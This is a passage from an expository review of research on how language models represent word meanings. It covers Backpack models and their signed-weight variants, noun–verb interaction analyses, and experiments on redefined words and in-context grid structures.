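The largest Backpack predicts text as well as its transformer would alone, but needs another 46 million parameters, nearly all of them for the sense vectors. It did better than the transformer at predicting the last word of a long passage (37.5% correct against 34.9%) but worse on a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). The Backpack's advantage in perplexity shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.1 as the models grow, so a larger Backpack, which Hewitt and colleagues did not train, might fall behind.

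Backpacks predict text much better with more vectors per word. In shorter training runs of the middle-sized model, perplexity fell from 38.6 with one vector per word to 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. More vectors also mean more parameters, so some of the improvement may come from size alone. Still, one static vector per word is clearly too few for a model that can only reweight its vectors. The version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbors is a Backpack with one vector per word and equal weights.

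Because the sense vectors are fixed, an experimenter can change one and see the effect in every sentence where the word appears. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of words like "nurse" and "CEO" favored one gender. They measured bias as the ratio of the model's probability for the favored pronoun, "he" or "she", to its probability for the other, so 1 means no bias. Removing sense 10 lowered this ratio from 4.34 to 2.88. Removing a gender direction from the input embeddings of an ordinary transformer lowered it only from 7.02 to 6.72. The content stored in those embeddings may matter less to the transformer's predictions, or the removed direction may have missed most of the relevant content.

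### What the weights can hide

The Backpack's weights come from a full transformer, which may construct new meanings to choose them. Suppose the transformer infers from "the bank has stopped answering its phones" that the bank is about to fail. It can then give more weight to a vector of "stopped" that makes "collapse" a more likely prediction. The final sum contains only stored vectors, but the transformer needed a constructed meaning to choose their weights.

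A long text also supplies so many sense vectors that the restriction may exclude very little. In a 768-dimensional space, 768 linearly independent vectors can be combined to reach any point if the weights are unrestricted. With 16 vectors per token, a text of 48 tokens has that many. The Backpack's weights are restricted, since they cannot be negative and must sum to 1. But Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a good enough network could use the sense vectors as an arbitrary basis, and say they do not know whether Backpacks can express everything that transformers can.

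A Backpack differs from selection mainly because every word in the text contributes. Selection, as defined at the start, uses only components stored for the word itself. A Backpack's vector at "bank" can include vectors that belong to "river" or "loan", so a good perplexity does not show that the stored vectors for "bank" were enough. In this respect, Arora and colleagues' rule is closer to pure selection, because it weights a word's own atoms. A stricter Backpack would use only the 16 vectors for "bank" at "bank". It would predict the next word badly, because the next word depends on the rest of the sentence, but researchers could test whether its vectors separate the senses of "bank".

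The same issue arises in Chinese, where many words consist of several characters. The characters for "electric" and "brain" together mean "computer". Sun and Hewitt (2023), in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, trained a Backpack that treats each character as a token. Its perplexity was 9.18, compared with 8.87 for a transformer the same size as the one inside the Backpack. In over 90% of cases, the characters' shares of the weight within a word changed by no more than 20% between contexts. A nearly constant sum of character vectors can thus represent a word. However, the vectors for "brain" were trained partly on texts about computers, so these vectors may already contain some of the combined meaning.

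### Subtracting a sense

A Backpack can ignore the river sense of "bank" but cannot count it as evidence against a word like "fishing". Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, removed this limit. Their model computes two sets of non-negative weights and subtracts one from the other:

$$A^\ell = A_1^\ell - \lambda_\ell A_2^\ell$$

It learns a separate factor $\lambda_\ell$ for each sense number. The sense vectors stay fixed and the prediction is still a linear function of their sum, but the weights can now be negative.

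Two vectors that share the weight under one sense number, $u = (1, 0)$ for finance and $v = (0, 1)$ for rivers, illustrate the effect. Non-negative weights that sum to 1 produce only points on the line segment between them, such as $0.8u + 0.2v$, which means "mostly finance, partly river". The point $1.5u - 0.5v = (1.5, -0.5)$ lies beyond $u$ and means "finance, and not river". The closest point on the segment is $u$, about 0.71 away. If the second coordinate is the score for "fishing", non-negative weights cannot lower that score below 0, but the signed weights here lower it to −0.5.

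A non-negative model can avoid this limit if it has more sense vectors. It could store $1.5u$ for the finance word under one sense number and $-0.5v$ for the river word under another. In an artificial task that required points beyond the line, the non-negative model's squared error was 0.275 with one sense vector per word and 0.002 with 16. The geometry therefore does not fully explain why signed weights also help real models with 16 vectors.

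The table compares models trained on Wikipedia text. All have about 70 million parameters except the 8-layer transformer, which has 51 million. Both kinds of Backpack contain an 8-layer transformer.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Transformer, 14 layers | 21.09 |
| Signed Backpack with a nonlinear network after the sum | 23.09 |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 23.38 |
| Signed Backpack | 23.52 |
| Original Backpack, non-negative weights | 24.60 |
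| Backpack with unrestricted weights | 26.67 |
| Backpack that must choose one vector per sense number | 31.58 |

Signed weights close 31% of the gap between the original Backpack and a transformer of equal size. The gain shrinks in larger models. At 350 million parameters, perplexity was 19.96 with signed weights, 20.48 with non-negative weights and 18.02 for a transformer.

Forcing an all-or-nothing choice gives much worse perplexity than mixing, which agrees with the earlier finding that weighting a word's senses works better than picking one. But perplexity also depends on how easily a model trains. Unrestricted weights can do everything that signed or non-negative weights can, yet they did worse than both, so some of the harm from an all-or-nothing choice may also come from difficulty in training.

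Skianis and colleagues give "bank" as an example. The table shows the weights of the word's own finance and river vectors at its position.

| Model and vector | River context | Financial context |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, finance | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Signed, river | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Non-negative, finance | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Non-negative, river | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The signed model subtracts the river vector strongly in the financial context and slightly in the river context, where a simple account of selection would predict a positive weight. The non-negative model raises the finance vector in the financial context and hardly changes the river vector.

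The sense vectors also seem to separate meanings better in the signed model, where one vector for "rock" favors words related to stone and another favors words related to music. In the non-negative model, the two vectors most specific to "rock" both mix these meanings, so a single sense vector can combine several senses.

Subtraction does not mainly resolve ambiguity, though. When Skianis and colleagues replaced the negative weights in a trained model with zeros, perplexity rose from 23.5 to 350. The prediction loss increased by 2.45 after words with one WordNet sense and by 2.24 after words with eight or more. If the model used subtraction mostly to cancel wrong senses, the loss should have increased more after ambiguous words.

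They also found no benefit from signed weights on the WiC sentence pairs. Every representation they tried was between 53% and 58% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The differences between signed and non-negative models were within the margin of error. The vectors of the transformers inside the Backpacks reached only 56% to 58%, so these small models do too poorly on WiC for the results to be much evidence for or against signed weights.

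### What a weighted sum costs

To estimate how much performance is lost by using only a weighted sum, Skianis and colleagues added a small nonlinear network after the sum. This network can add content that no weighted sum of the stored vectors contains. Adding it lowered the signed Backpack's perplexity by 0.43, which is 18% of the 2.43-point gap between that model and the 14-layer transformer.

They attribute the other 82% to depth. The Backpack uses about 19 million parameters for its sense vectors, while the transformer of equal size uses that many for six more layers. An 8-layer transformer without sense vectors beats the signed Backpack by only 0.14. This roughly agrees with Hewitt and colleagues, whose Backpacks also predicted text about as well as the transformers inside them.

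The 18% does not measure how much of a transformer's work is construction. A network applied after the sum cannot recover information lost in the sum, so a better design might gain more than 0.43. A transformer can also build new content in its extra layers, so even if the rest of the gap is due to depth, some of it could still come from construction.

### Rebuilding an ordinary transformer

Skianis and colleagues also ran a test on an ordinary transformer. An attention head applies a fixed matrix to the vectors it attends to. Applying the same matrix to a token's input embedding gives a fixed vector for that token, much like a sense vector. The 14-layer transformer has 112 heads, so each token gets 112 such vectors without any new training.

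Rebuilding the transformer's output from these vectors left a relative error of 0.85, where 0 is a perfect match and an output of all zeros scores 1. Skianis and colleagues conclude that most of a transformer does not fit the Backpack form. On the SimLex-999 test, the fixed vectors had a correlation of 0.32 with human judgments of word similarity, compared with 0.44 for a trained Backpack's sense vectors.

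This is the closest thing to a direct test of selection in an ordinary transformer, but the error includes more than constructed content. In a real transformer, heads after the first layer apply their matrices to vectors that earlier layers have changed. The reconstruction also leaves out the feed-forward layers. If one of them only doubled the money component of "bank", that would be selection, but it would still add to the reconstruction error.

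A more specific test would be to rebuild a word's sense centroids from its static components, but nobody seems to have tried this. A researcher could find the atoms of "bank" in the input embeddings and carry them to a later layer with a linear map fitted on other words, since directions can change between layers. The researcher would then find the weights for these atoms that best reproduce each sense centroid. Atoms from an unrelated word would provide a baseline. Atoms from "loan" would be a harder comparison, because if they fit the financial centroid equally well, the centroid's content could just as easily have come from neighboring words.

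### Word, class and interaction

A different approach is to ask whether a word's use in context is more than the word plus a general effect of that kind of use. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues tested this with 78 word forms that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk". They averaged each word's contextual vectors separately for its noun and verb uses, and split each average into four parts:

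$$M(w, k) = \mu + \alpha(w) + \beta(k) + \gamma(w, k)$$

For "walk" as a verb, $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha$ is what "walk" has in both classes, and $\beta$ is what the verbs have in common. The *interaction* $\gamma$ is what remains, the part specific to "walk" as a verb. Random differences between sentences could inflate it, so they computed the parts on two halves of the data and counted only what was consistent across both.

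They repeated the analysis with 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. The table shows the share of the variation among the averages that each part accounts for in the last layer of each of six left-to-right models.

| Part | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–84% | 83–90% |
| Class | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction | 10–25% | 5–9% |

The interaction is larger between nouns and verbs than between subjects and objects. This makes sense, because "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb can differ in meaning as well as grammar. These sizes are shares of the differences between averages, but in a single contextual vector, the interaction accounts for only 2% to 8% of the variation.

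The interaction is less than 1% at layer 0 and grows through the network. It has to start near zero because "walk" has the same input embedding as a noun and as a verb. It would then have to grow under either selection or construction.

Neighboring words could produce an interaction without any change to the word itself, for example if "walk" usually follows "the" as a noun and "to" as a verb. Houghton and colleagues tried to predict the interaction from the vector at the previous position, using a linear map fitted on other words. The map accounted for 8% to 21% of the interaction in the last layer. The rest depends on how the model combines the particular word with its context, so it cannot be explained by a rule that copies information from the previous position in the same way for every word.

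They also trained classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the noun and verb uses of each word after removing the difference that all the words share. In the largest model of each family, the probes were 90% and 94% accurate at telling nouns from verbs, and 80% and 84% accurate at telling subjects from objects, where chance is 50%. They conclude that the interaction itself carries information about the class. But the probes worked on individual occurrences, which also contain traces of the surrounding words. A probe that detected "the" or "to" just before "walk" could score well with no interaction. The test based on the previous position measures only the size of the interaction, so it does not show what the probes used.

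### Selection also produces an interaction

An interaction may seem to favor construction, since neither the word alone nor the class alone accounts for it. But selection predicts one too. Take two words and two classes, and let $a$ and $b$ be the average vectors for "walk" as a noun and as a verb, and $c$ and $d$ those for "run". The interaction for "walk" as a noun is its average minus the word's average and the class's average, plus the overall average:

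$$\gamma = a - \frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{a+c}{2} + \frac{a+b+c+d}{4} = \frac{a-b-c+d}{4}$$

It is zero only if $a - b = c - d$, meaning that the difference between noun and verb is exactly the same for "walk" as for "run".

Suppose each word stores one vector per class and context selects one of them. Let "walk" have (3, 1) as a noun and (1, 1) as a verb, and let "run" have (1, 3) and (1, 1). The noun-verb differences are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the interaction for "walk" as a noun is (0.5, −0.5), even though the model constructed no new vector. There is no reason for all words to store the same difference, so selection alone should nearly always produce an interaction.

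The size of the interaction doesn't measure construction, however, because a layer can construct something new without leaving any interaction. If a layer adds the same new vector to every verb, then $a - b = c - d$ for every pair of words, even if none of their input embeddings contained anything like that vector.

Some interaction may also come from the network's design. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language in which words and classes had only separate, additive effects. Networks with a nonlinear activation function still developed a small interaction, which a purely linear network cannot do. The method detected this interaction in 45% of runs, compared with an expected false-alarm rate of 5%.

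These results are about grammatical classes and do not extend straightforwardly to word senses. Many words can be both nouns and verbs, but hardly any other word has the two main senses of "bank". The method could work for regular polysemy, where many words share a pair of related senses. For example, "lamb" and "chicken" can each mean an animal or its meat.

### New and redefined words

A better test of whether models construct meanings uses a meaning that the word's stored vector cannot contain. Current models can use words with such meanings, but it is less clear where the meanings come from.

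*Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) tests a new token that has no meaning from training. The researchers put it in an ordinary sentence, for example as something that residents do to their windows before a hurricane, and asked versions of Llama-3 8B, some of them further trained to learn new words, for a definition. When the token stood in for a genetics term, some definitions described a kind of gene, while others said only that it was a hypothetical word.

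The model can use the rest of the sentence to define the word, so a good definition does not show that the word's own vector holds the meaning. Prompts that ask for a word's sense have the same problem. To test whether the vector holds the meaning, researchers could copy only the vector at the new token into another prompt and ask for the definition there.

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as if it were another, and then asked it to complete a sentence. For example, if "letter" means "mouse", the model should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". Across 870 ordered pairs of words, the redefinition raised the average probability of the redefined word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59%, and lowered that of the word it replaced ("mouse") from 18% to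 2%.

A single ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs was enough to undo the redefinition and make "mouse" the preferred completion again. Without the explicit instruction, a sentence in which a letter eats crumbs had almost no effect, so one unusual use did not teach the model a new meaning.

These results come from one model's answers and don't show whether its vectors changed. The model may have worked out that the cat chased a mouse and then written "letter" in place of "mouse", without changing what the vector for "letter" represents. Even if that vector did change, the model could have copied the new content from what it stores for "mouse", which appears in the instruction. This would count as construction for "letter", but a Backpack could do it by giving weight to the vectors for "mouse".

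Old meanings can also interfere with new ones, as they did in the experiment that redefined "doctor" as "forest". One task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Larger models of the time did worse than smaller ones, and in over half of the model families the largest did no better than chance. The proposed explanation was that larger models are more confident of the usual definitions.

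*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) compares choosing a meaning with inferring one in four models that both process text and generate images. The researchers took the vector at a word in a sentence and had the model generate an image from it. Each trial used two contexts and counted as a success only if both images showed the intended object.

| Model | Words with two meanings | Objects described but not named |
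|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 12.5 of 20 | 2 of 30 |
| Show-o2 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 30 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 15 of 20 | 4 of 30 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 15 of 20 | 6 of 30 |

(The half point arises because the researchers averaged two orders of the sentences.)

The pictures usually matched an ambiguous word's meaning in the sentence. They seldom showed an object that the model had to infer from a description that did not name it. This suggests that a word's vector reflects a choice between the word's own meanings more readily than content inferred from the context. But a failed picture is weak evidence that the content is missing, because the model might represent it at another position or in a form that does not affect the picture. Show-o2's eight successes and HunyuanImage-3.0's six are more than chance would explain, so inferred content does sometimes reach the word's vector.

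### Familiar words in a new arrangement

The most detailed evidence on new meanings comes from an artificial task. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR* 2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by moving at random between neighboring squares. The list did not include a description of the grid, and the words' ordinary meanings are unrelated to it.

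After enough steps, the model mostly predicted words from neighboring squares. The average vectors of the 16 words at layer 26 also formed a grid when plotted along their two main directions of variation. When the researchers arranged words in a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26, matching their positions in the ring.

Context did not always replace the old meanings. When the researchers put the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two main directions still showed the usual order from Monday to Sunday, and the next two showed the new order. The model nevertheless learned to predict the scrambled order well. At least in this case, the context added structure alongside the stored meaning.

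No single word stores its place on the grid, so this looks like construction. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Some attention heads copy information from the previous token, which in this task is always a neighbor on the grid. A word's average vector therefore becomes a mixture of its own vector and its neighbors' vectors. To test the idea, Arditi gave each word a random vector $e_i$ and added the average of its neighbors' vectors once:

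$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbors of word $i$. The random vectors showed no grid before this step and a clear one after it. In Llama, disabling the 32 heads that attend most strongly to the previous token disrupted the grid and lowered accuracy from about 90% to 30%. Disabling 32 random heads lowered it only to about 85%.

On this account, a weighted sum of stored vectors, like the one a Backpack computes, can produce a structure that no single word's vectors contain. Arditi acknowledges that this explanation is incomplete. Real attention heads transform what they copy, and heads that attend to the previous token are active from the start, while the grid becomes clear only after many steps.

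In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They mixed steps from a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, and found the two structures in separate sets of directions within the same vectors. They say that copying neighbors should instead produce a single blend. Applying Arditi's one-step mixture to random vectors with both sets of neighbors would test that claim directly.

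Kowalyshyn and colleagues also copied the model's activation at the last word of a text from one structure into a text from the other. This made the word's neighbors in the first structure more likely, including words that had never followed it in the second text. They take this as evidence that the model represents the overall structure as well as the steps it has observed. However, those steps may have occurred in the text the activation came from, so the activation could encode remembered steps rather than the whole grid.

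The model may also make little use of the grid in its vectors. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The prompt contained a long random walk followed by examples of a simple rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. They reached about 40% accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid and generally did worse on other layouts.

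When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models were right more than 75% of the time on the 4 × 4 grid, so difficulty with the rule does not explain all of the failure. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' vectors reflected the grid less well in the examples of the rule than in the random walk. If the vectors' arrangement comes from the words just before them, as Arditi proposes, the arrangement should weaken when those words change.
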